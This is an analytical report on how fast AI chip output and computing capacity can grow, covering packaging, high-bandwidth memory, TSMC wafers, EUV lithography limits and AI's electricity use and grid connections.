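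The assumed wafer price and timing each change the estimate of AI's share by a percentage point or two. Epoch AI's range for a 5 nm wafer is $16,000 to $19,000, and a higher price means TSMC's revenue represents fewer wafers, which raises AI's share. The assumed delay between finishing a logic wafer and selling the chip is 10 weeks in Epoch AI's methodology, 12 in its FAQ and 16 in its first analysis.

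Leaving out some chip designers, including Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, probably matters least for these shares. Their AI chips can use at most the remaining 10% of HBM supply and 13% of packaging capacity, and some of that packaging capacity was probably idle. The remaining share of logic is far larger, but most of it goes to phones, PCs and other products.

Leaving out Huawei has little effect on AI's share of TSMC's wafers, because Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, but it has more effect on estimates of how many AI chips the world makes. The HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024 also complicates the timing, because it counts towards that year's supply even if they put it into AI chips a year later.

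## How fast chip output can grow

AI chip output will probably keep growing until 2030, but more slowly than its recent rate of 2.5 times a year. The world's stock of EUV machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips, is on course to grow by about 20% a year, and chips have been getting roughly 35% more efficient each year. Together, those rates would multiply AI compute by about 1.6 each year. For faster growth, AI's share of the world's chips would have to keep rising, or the machines and chips would have to improve faster than expected.

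### The growth rate so far

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for global AI computing capacity, and the gap between them can look like a sudden slowdown. In January 2026, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You put it at about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

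Both figures measure the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI presented the January figure as growth in total capacity, but Emberson says in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it too came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales. The main difference is that the January estimate includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

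The quarterly data behind the January estimate show that most of the slowdown after that rush had happened by 2024. Nvidia sold about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 a year later, 5.8 times as many, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2024 it was selling 830,000 a quarter, which works out to growth of about 2.3 times a year.

If output grows 3.3 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 23 months. At 2.5 times a year, it takes 30 months. Over four years, the faster rate multiplies output by 119 and the slower one by 39.

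It's harder to tell whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but not enough to rule out chance, and the data may cover a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but hadn't recorded any revenue from them by the end of July. But the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

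The method also makes short-term changes hard to see, including any change of pace in the latest one or two quarters. Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides Nvidia's sales among calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate within each reporting period.

### Packaging

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI companies couldn't get enough advanced packaging. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses.

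Packaging can expand this fast because it is much simpler than making the chips, and because other companies can do some of the work. Nvidia has hired Amkor to package H200s bound for China, and Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB, an Intel technology that joins dies with small silicon bridges.

Packaging is still in short supply. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis described it as tight but easing, and said TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its logic wafers could fill. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's packaging technology because customers who can package their chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers.

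### High-bandwidth memory

As packaging eased in 2025, HBM became the main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

HBM is hard to expand partly because it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Each HBM die needs room for the vertical connections that run through the stack and the circuits of a much wider data link, so fewer memory cells fit on it. Stacking also wastes good silicon, since one bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack. If every layer had a 98% chance of working, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, but 78% of twelve-layer stacks would. Google and Amazon are both moving from eight layers to twelve.

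Speed requirements make this worse. Nvidia and other customers want HBM4, the newest generation, to carry about 11 billion bits a second through each connection. According to SemiAnalysis, memory makers struggle to produce enough dies that run this fast, and Micron is further behind than SK Hynix and Samsung.

HBM's share of spending on AI chip components reached 63% at the end of 2025, mainly because each chip contains more of it. Between 2024 and 2025, total component spending by the four largest designers rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM. Spending on HBM grew more than 2.5-fold, while spending on everything else roughly doubled. Packaging fell from 19% to 15% of the total, and parts such as power delivery fell from 15% to about 10%. The 63% figure is fairly uncertain. The true share could be as low as 54% if Epoch AI's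 estimate of memory costs is too high and its other estimates are too low, or as high as 73% if the reverse is true.

The amount of HBM per chip is still rising. SemiAnalysis says Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and the later Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. A memory maker that doubled its HBM output could then supply fewer Rubin Ultra chips than it had Rubin chips.

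Memory makers also now have less reason to favour HBM. HBM was once much more profitable than ordinary memory, but shortages have raised the price of ordinary memory so much that by March 2026 its profit margins had roughly caught up with those on existing HBM contracts. SemiAnalysis expected AI companies to have to pay more for HBM in their 2027 contracts.

Weak demand for phones and PCs would free some memory capacity for HBM. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80% of the HBM needed in 2026, measured in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as the memory in those devices, so the freed wafers would supply only about 20–27% of the HBM needed. SemiAnalysis expected shipments to fall by only 10–15%, and thought memory makers had already allowed for that in their plans.

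### Logic wafers

In 2026 logic wafers became the tightest constraint, especially those from TSMC's 3 nm node, N3. Tom's Hardware reported that Wei said in November 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him not to worry about their power supply, because they had planned it years ahead and TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

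TSMC can't install more equipment because its cleanrooms, the dust-free spaces where it makes chips, are full. Building a new factory with a cleanroom takes two to three years, much longer than some data centres take. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that Amazon had built some data centres in as little as eight months.

Until new factories open, TSMC is increasing output from its existing ones. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3 nm (N3) lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC would send some manufacturing steps to other factories. TSMC is also converting equipment from its 5 nm node to N3. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, so some of these conversions move capacity from one AI chip to another.

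These measures add little compared with demand. When Google asked for a large increase, TSMC reportedly offered 5–10% more wafers for 2026 and said it would work on increasing supply for 2027. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to fall short of demand until about 2028.

### What the chipmakers are building

TSMC plans capital expenditure of $60–64 billion in 2026. In July it raised the budget to this level from $52–56 billion, and in October it left it unchanged. About 70–80% is for advanced manufacturing, and 10–20% is for packaging, testing and related work.

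Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way, as 张 reported. Over the next several years it plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. The projects that matter most to the N3 shortage open in 2027 and 2028:

| Project | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Second Arizona factory | Built, with equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
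| Additional N3 factory in Tainan, Taiwan | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |

TSMC is also planning an N3 factory in Japan. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but Wei said the schedule would depend on demand. A team has visited Texas to assess it as another location.

Wei said TSMC is also discussing whether it could use some of the capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, and that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. Even if the companies reach a deal, that capacity will take years to arrive. Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a new manufacturing technology, build the capacity and reach high volume.

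TSMC's capital spending will probably rise further. Its board approved about $146.6 billion in capital budgets during 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026), more than twice what the company plans to spend this year. Forecasts for 2027 spending average $75 billion, 21% more than in 2026, and UBS forecasts $90 billion, 45% more. But wafer capacity grows more slowly than spending because newer factories cost more.

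TSMC could afford to build faster, but it worries about having too many factories if demand falls. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because several customers are planning to win the same business. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Wei expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way.

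Memory makers have even higher profits to invest. Wei pointed to one memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. But memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, so for now much of the extra HBM has to come from wafers that would have become ordinary memory. TrendForce expects HBM's share of memory wafers to rise from 22% to 30% during 2027. That alone would increase the number of HBM wafers by 36%.

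Memory makers have also been signing longer contracts, and in March Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals. A factory takes two or three years to build, so contracts of that length make it safer for a memory maker to start building one.

### The limit on EUV machines

In March 2026 Patel predicted that the supply of ASML's EUV machines would become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029.

He calculated how many machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

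1. A gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory.
2. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do around 590,000 passes a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

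ASML could make about 70 machines in 2026, and Patel expected it to make 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. Chipmakers already had 250–300, so the total would reach about 700 in 2030. If those machines were used only for AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

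Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, so his limit allows a lot of growth. The amount depends on AI's share of the EUV machines. The last column below is based on the assumptions that a gigawatt of chips keeps needing the same number of EUV passes and that computing per watt improves by 35% a year, the rate between Nvidia's A100 and H100 according to Epoch AI's data.

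| AI's share of EUV capacity in 2030 | AI chips made that year | Yearly growth in gigawatts from 2026 | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 GW | 1.14× | 1.5× |
| 50% | 100 GW | 1.35× | 1.8× |
| 100% | 200 GW | 1.6× | 2.2× |

Even if AI used every EUV machine in the world, growth would be slightly slower than the recent 2.5-fold a year. Patel's August forecast of 90–100 gigawatts in 2029 would take more than half of the roughly 600 machines his figures imply for that year.

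His figures also support the earlier view that growth will slow sharply once AI's share of wafers stops rising. Going from about 275 machines to 700 in five years means growing 20% a year, close to the 17% annual growth in total wafer output assumed in the earlier worked example.

Factories could limit chip output more than EUV machines do. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, producing 200 gigawatts of chips a year would take 11 million 3 nm wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm combined in 2025.

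Making more EUV machines each year is hard because so many specialised suppliers have to expand together. Patel says ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers. One of them, Carl Zeiss, probably has fewer than a thousand people making the 18 or so extremely precise mirrors in each machine. ASML has fallen behind its own plans before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted enough capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but Patel's figure for 2026 is only 70.

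Patel's forecast may still be too low. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. Patel's calculation also leaves out improvements in the machines' speed, although ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the average machine processed 50% more wafers by 2030, the limit would rise from 200 to 300 gigawatts. TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company didn't foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but those plans are for much slower growth than AI companies want.

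Chipmakers could also go back to 7 nm chips, which they can make with older lithography machines. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that this might add 50–100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel thought it could happen if compute became valuable enough, but the chips would be much slower and use more power. The old factories would have to stop making their current products.

### Taking wafers from phones

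Redirecting existing wafers to AI is quicker than building factories, and AI companies have already gained a lot this way. According to SemiAnalysis's history of Apple and TSMC, smartphones fell from 46% of TSMC's revenue to 29%, while high-performance computing rose from 36% to 58%. By the third quarter of 2026, smartphones were down to 21%.

Fairly little N3 capacity remains for AI to take over. SemiAnalysis considered a scenario in which a quarter of phone makers' N3 wafers, about 109,000, move to AI. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, they would supply about 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips, or 7% of what he expected the world to add in 2026. Even all of the phone makers' N3 wafers would supply only about 8 gigawatts.

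The extra chips would need memory too. By Patel's figures, 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips take 340,000 memory wafers, so designers would gain little from the extra logic chips unless they could also get more HBM.

Offering TSMC more money won't necessarily get a customer more wafers. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because that could drive customers out of business. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give capacity to customers whose demand looks stable, and is keener to make Amazon's general-purpose processors than its AI chips. Nvidia got the largest allocation partly because it placed non-cancellable orders much earlier than Google or Amazon did.

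Smartphones still bring in a fifth of TSMC's revenue, so Patel's claim in March that phone and PC makers had almost no capacity left to give up seems too strong for TSMC as a whole. Many of the newest phone chips are moving to the 2 nm node, N2, and AI chips are starting to follow. AMD's MI400 already uses N2 for its main compute dies. SemiAnalysis expects Apple, which bought nearly all of TSMC's N3 output at first, to take less than half of N2.

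### More computing from each chip

Better chips raise AI compute without using more wafers. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 provides 1.8 times as much computing per watt as an A100, which came out two years earlier. The gain was larger for Google's TPU v6e, which provides about 2.8 times as much computing per watt as the TPU v5e.

Smaller transistors now account for only part of this. TSMC says that chips made on A14, the node it plans to bring into volume production in 2028, will use 25–30% less power than N2 chips at the same speed and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. The power saving amounts to 33–43% more computing per watt over two or three years.

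Designers have gained more by using shorter numbers. They optimised the A100 for 16-bit numbers and the H100 for 8-bit numbers, while Rubin works mostly with 4-bit and 6-bit. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so halving the length can roughly double a chip's speed. But 4-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice, to a single bit, and models may lose too much accuracy well before that.

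Faster links between chips also help, particularly for inference. Large models run on many chips at once, and these chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Patel says Blackwell systems can be about 20 times as fast as Hopper systems (the H100's generation) at running some large models quickly, even though their manufacturing processes are similar and their rated speeds differ only two- or threefold. H100-equivalents don't capture this kind of improvement.

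The energy efficiency of all ordinary chips has a physical limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates this limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. The estimate covers the energy used to switch transistors and send signals along wires, as well as the current that leaks away. For switching, it starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat.

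The central estimate was a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency improves by 35% a year, chips will reach that limit around 2040. In 2030, their efficiency would be about 1/25 of the limit. The limit is therefore too distant to stop growth this decade, though progress may slow long before 2040 because the easiest savings tend to come first.

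## How much electricity AI uses and how fast supply can be added

AI will probably use 0.6–1% of the world's electricity in 2026, far less than its 90% share of high-bandwidth memory. The world has enough electricity for AI for now, but developers struggle to get hundreds of megawatts to one site on time because power lines and power plants usually take longer to build than data centres.

### Counting chips

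Nobody meters AI's electricity use worldwide, so researchers have to estimate it. In one such estimate, Epoch AI adds up the rated power of every AI chip sold, which is the most each should draw, and multiplies the total by its usual factor of 2.5 to include the rest of the data centre. By this count, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of 31.

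The multiplier comes mainly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Epoch AI calculates that a server needs 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors and links between chips. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40%. Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 and 1.4 gives 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 40% of the total power.

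The 30 gigawatts is capacity, the power the data centres would draw if every chip ran at full power at once. On average they draw less. For example, 20 gigawatts of capacity running at an average load of 70% draws 14 gigawatts, or about 123 terawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year.

The 20 gigawatts in the example would use 0.43% of the world's electricity, based on total use in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 27,700 terawatt-hours. World demand grew 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, which brings the total to about 28,500 terawatt-hours.

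By the same arithmetic, AI used roughly 90–150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Its power needs have been doubling every year, so its capacity averaged about 22 gigawatts over the year. Perhaps a fifth of the chips sold were still waiting to be installed. The low estimate assumes the rest ran at 60% of capacity, and the high estimate assumes every chip was running, at 80%. Another doubling in 2026 would bring the range to 180–300 terawatt-hours.

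Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, also worked from the supply chain, but started with TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, which limits how many accelerators its customers can make. In *Artificial intelligence*, a paper in the energy journal *Joule*, De Vries-Gao (2025) estimated that AI hardware was drawing 5.3–9.4 gigawatts. Over a full year, this would come to 46–82 terawatt-hours (quoted in FlowingData, 2025), or 11–20% of what all data centres used in 2024.

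His range is lower mostly because it leaves out chips made during 2025. Halving Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts to remove a year of growth, and assuming a 70% load, gives 10.5 gigawatts, slightly above the top of his range.

### Modelling data centres

The other main method models all the equipment in data centres, whether or not it runs AI. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, did this for the US at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They went through these steps:

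1. Take market researchers' figures for the servers and accelerators shipped each year.
2. Estimate how many are still switched on, assuming that an accelerator lasts five years.
3. Multiply each type by its average power draw, which depends on how busy it is.
4. Add storage and network equipment.
5. Multiply by the extra power that each kind of building needs for cooling and electrical losses.

Researchers found that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect this to reach 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521–843 terawatt-hours.

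The IEA uses a similar method for the whole world. Its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimated that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, and *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), shows use by conventional data centres growing 40%. For the total to rise from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours at those rates, AI-focused data centres must have used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025.

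| What | Year | Terawatt-hours | Share of electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware made before 2025 | One full year | 46–82 | 0.2–0.3% of world | De Vries-Gao |
| All AI chips | 2025 | 90–150 | 0.3–0.5% of world | Calculated from Epoch AI's capacity |
| AI-focused data centres | 2025 | About 170 | 0.6% of world | Calculated from the IEA's growth rates |
| All AI chips | 2026 | 180–300 | 0.6–1% of world | Calculated, if capacity doubles |
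| All data centres | 2025 | 485 | 1.7% of world | IEA |
| All data centres | 2026 | About 560 | 1.9% of world | Calculated from the IEA's path to 2030 |
| US data centres | 2024 | 192 | 4.7% of US | Smith and colleagues |
| US data centres | 2026 | 240–300 | 6–7% of US | Calculated from IEA and Berkeley Lab projections |
| US data centres | 2030 | 649 (521–843) | 11.8% of US | Smith and colleagues |
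| All data centres | 2030 | 950 | About 3% of world | IEA |

For AI alone in the US, Ostrovsky gives "only a few percent" of electricity use in mid-2026, less than lighting or air conditioning.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing capacity with use. Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, wrote that AI data centres "were using about 29.6 gigawatts" in late 2025. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for what the chips would need at full power, and actual use was probably about half that.

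Researchers also know little about how heavily the chips are used. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, that training servers run at 80% of their computing capacity, and that inference servers will run at 20% in 2030. If power rises linearly with use, a server draws 84% of its rated power in training but only 36% in inference. When they raised both the idle power and the use of inference servers to 30%, their forecast for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours, with no extra equipment. No other single change they tested affected the forecast as much.

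Estimates of AI's electricity use also depend on what is counted as AI. An "AI-focused data centre" may also run ordinary software, and some accelerators are in conventional data centres. By the IEA's count, accelerated servers used 62 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 15% of data-centre electricity. AI-focused data centres would have used about 113 terawatt-hours that year, based on the 170 terawatt-hours calculated above and the IEA's 50% growth rate.

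Companies could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing their figures, but they rarely separate AI from their other computing. w.media's *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'* describes de Vries-Gao's method as a response to increasingly scarce disclosures. Even the number of accelerators is uncertain. Smith and colleagues found that market researchers had cut some forecasts of 2030 shipments by as much as half, while raising revenue forecasts, because customers were buying fewer, more powerful chips.

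OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which could use at most 16.6 terawatt-hours in a year, including research and training. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026), an article on an academic blog, estimated 20 terawatt-hours for answering users' queries alone, by assuming that a quarter of the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on this went on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity must therefore be much less than a quarter of the cost. Correcting this overestimate strengthens the article's conclusion that current AI use needs little electricity.

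Forecasts based on construction plans vary even more. Developers often apply for grid connections in several places when they intend to build in only one, so adding up the applications counts the same data centre more than once. They also tend to ask for bigger connections than they need at first. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity on average. At that rate, US data centres averaging 74 gigawatts in 2030 would need connections for 148 gigawatts, so treating connection capacity as consumption would double the estimate.

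The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation that works with power companies, estimated in 2026 that US data centres would use 383–793 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. The IEA's figure is 426 terawatt-hours. EPRI's range starts from existing and announced projects, and David Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, reads it as showing where developers want power.

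### Earlier forecasts that proved too high

In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants, and investors lost money. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who helped refute the claim, has warned against similar forecasts ever since.

Koomey and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. The increase made companies pay attention to efficiency, and electricity use grew little between 2010 and 2018 even though people did far more online. Koomey and Masanet point out that AI companies at first bought whatever hardware they could get, and began to care about efficiency only when supplies ran short. The two advise caution about every projection, including modest ones, and prefer to compare several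 scenarios.

There is less reason to expect savings like those of the 2010s. Much of that saving came from moving work from inefficient company server rooms to large cloud data centres. As Mytton says, AI developers already use large modern data centres, so they can't make that saving again.

AI has also become more efficient, but its total electricity use has not fallen. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional web search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But people are giving AI harder work, and making a video or completing a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer.

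Recent forecasts have held up better than those of 1999. The 17% growth in 2025 matched the IEA's projection. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected 325–580 terawatt-hours for the US in 2028, and the new estimate for that year, 464, is near the middle of that range. But Smith and colleagues revised the estimate of recent use down to the bottom of the earlier report's range, partly because companies had shipped fewer GPUs than that report assumed.

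### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Epoch AI estimated these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, from permits, or from the number of chips where it knows it. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures also leave out the power used for cooling. Epoch AI normally adds 20% for hyperscalers' sites and 40% for others, which would bring New Carlisle to 1.24 gigawatts and Colossus 2 to 1.32.

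Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, because newer chips raise the amount of calculation per watt by about 40% a year.

Sites now under construction suggest that the power of the largest AI site will grow more slowly than it has so far. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be around 3,600 megawatts by then. Epoch AI counts only projects where construction has started, so a bigger site could still appear, but its builders would have to work unusually fast.

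### How much power the largest training run will need

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4–16 gigawatts. The forecast, published as EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), rests on a simple relationship:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in the length of the run)**

Training compute had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The researchers expected that to continue, with chips becoming 33–52% more efficient and training runs 10–20% longer each year. With middle values, the power a run draws grows about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15)). When they repeatedly drew random values from each range, 80% of the results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. Leading runs drew 100–150 megawatts in 2025, so growth at those rates would bring them to 1–2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts in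 2030.

The lower end of the forecast assumes that power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, as it has in the past. Power would grow faster only if developers used more chips at once to make up for run lengths increasing more slowly, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead. The researchers didn't check whether anyone could supply 16 gigawatts, and they thought growth at the top of the range was less likely to be achievable.

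Early evidence points to the bottom of the range or below it. At 2.2- to 2.9-fold growth, the largest training run would have needed roughly 220–440 megawatts by early 2026. Dylan Patel estimates that the initial training of Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts. Other developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

A training run that needs several gigawatts might not fit on one site. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, and none of the sites that Epoch AI tracks will have half that by 2028. But developers can split a run between sites if fast fibre-optic links keep the model's parameters synchronised. Google has already trained its Gemini models across more than one metropolitan area. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

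The same paper's estimate of total AI capacity already looks too low. It put US capacity at 5 gigawatts and assumed that the US had half the world's total, which implies 10 gigawatts worldwide. Five months later, Epoch AI estimated 30 gigawatts by counting chips. AI capacity can't have tripled in that time, so most of the difference must come from the different methods. The paper also called more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 plausible. If Patel is right that companies will add 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027, the world will pass 100 in 2027.

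### Connecting to the grid

Before a large data centre or power plant can connect to the grid, the operator studies how it would change the flow of power. If a line or substation would overload, somebody has to upgrade it first. Operators generally study projects in the order in which developers applied, so a project that is ready to build can wait behind others that may never go ahead. If one of those drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies.

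Works in Progress, a magazine about technology and economic growth, reports that the median US power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. A large data centre takes only about two years to build, so it could be finished long before the new plants meant to supply it are connected.

Equipment is also in short supply. A data centre needs transformers to lower the high voltage of transmission lines to the levels its equipment uses. Manufacturers make the largest transformers to order, and utilities need transformers from the same factories to replace old units and connect new power plants. Kauf lists transformers, gas turbines, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, alongside memory and advanced packaging for chips.

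AI also makes unusual demands on a grid because the thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together. A data centre's load can therefore swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

Local opposition can add to the delays. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, while others blame the grid operator's forecasts. Ostrovsky notes that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

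China has fewer problems of this kind. In a 2025 argument for faster permitting in the US, Anthropic wrote that China had connected over 400 gigawatts of new power in a year, while the US had connected several dozen. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than their capacity suggests, but the gap is still large. The extra power hasn't given China a lead in AI computing, because China lacks enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

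### Generating power on site

Developers that can't wait for the grid can build their own power plants, usually with natural gas turbines. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Colossus 1 started this way, and nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after the turbines arrived.

A data centre that runs on its own power without a grid connection needs spare generators, because it can't draw on hundreds of other plants when one breaks down, as a grid can. The IEA calculates that such a site must install 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3–1.7 gigawatts of generators. Turbines are scarce, and world orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

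Forecasts of how much on-site power companies will build differ widely. Kauf shows 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects planned for US data centres. The IEA reports from satellite images that builders have begun work on only about a fifth of the projects, and it expects 15–27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. SemiAnalysis is far more optimistic. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) argue that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, and that by 2028 more than half of each year's new US data-centre capacity will be powered on site. Their title suggests a total of over 40 gigawatts by then.

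Equipment orders favour SemiAnalysis's view. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders in September. If all this equipment goes to data centres and their owners install 30–70% more capacity than they need, it could power 44–58 gigawatts of data centres. But manufacturers still have to deliver it, and each site needs a gas pipeline and permits. The IEA published its range in April, so the range may be out of date. But the agency's doubt that on-site power is always faster still applies while turbines are in short supply.

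Technology companies have also signed contracts to buy electricity from nuclear plants. A contract with an existing plant secures electricity for the buyer but adds none to the grid. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, would add supply, but few developers are counting on them before 2030.

### Using less power at peak hours

Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users drew less power at peak hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That is equal to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44.

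Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that US data centres will draw an average of 52 gigawatts more in 2030 than in 2024. In theory, the existing power system could meet all of that extra demand if data centres were flexible.

At Patel's price for renting compute, a gigawatt brings in $10–15 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of the computing would cost only $25–37 million a year. Owners could avoid this loss by switching to batteries or on-site generators at peak hours.

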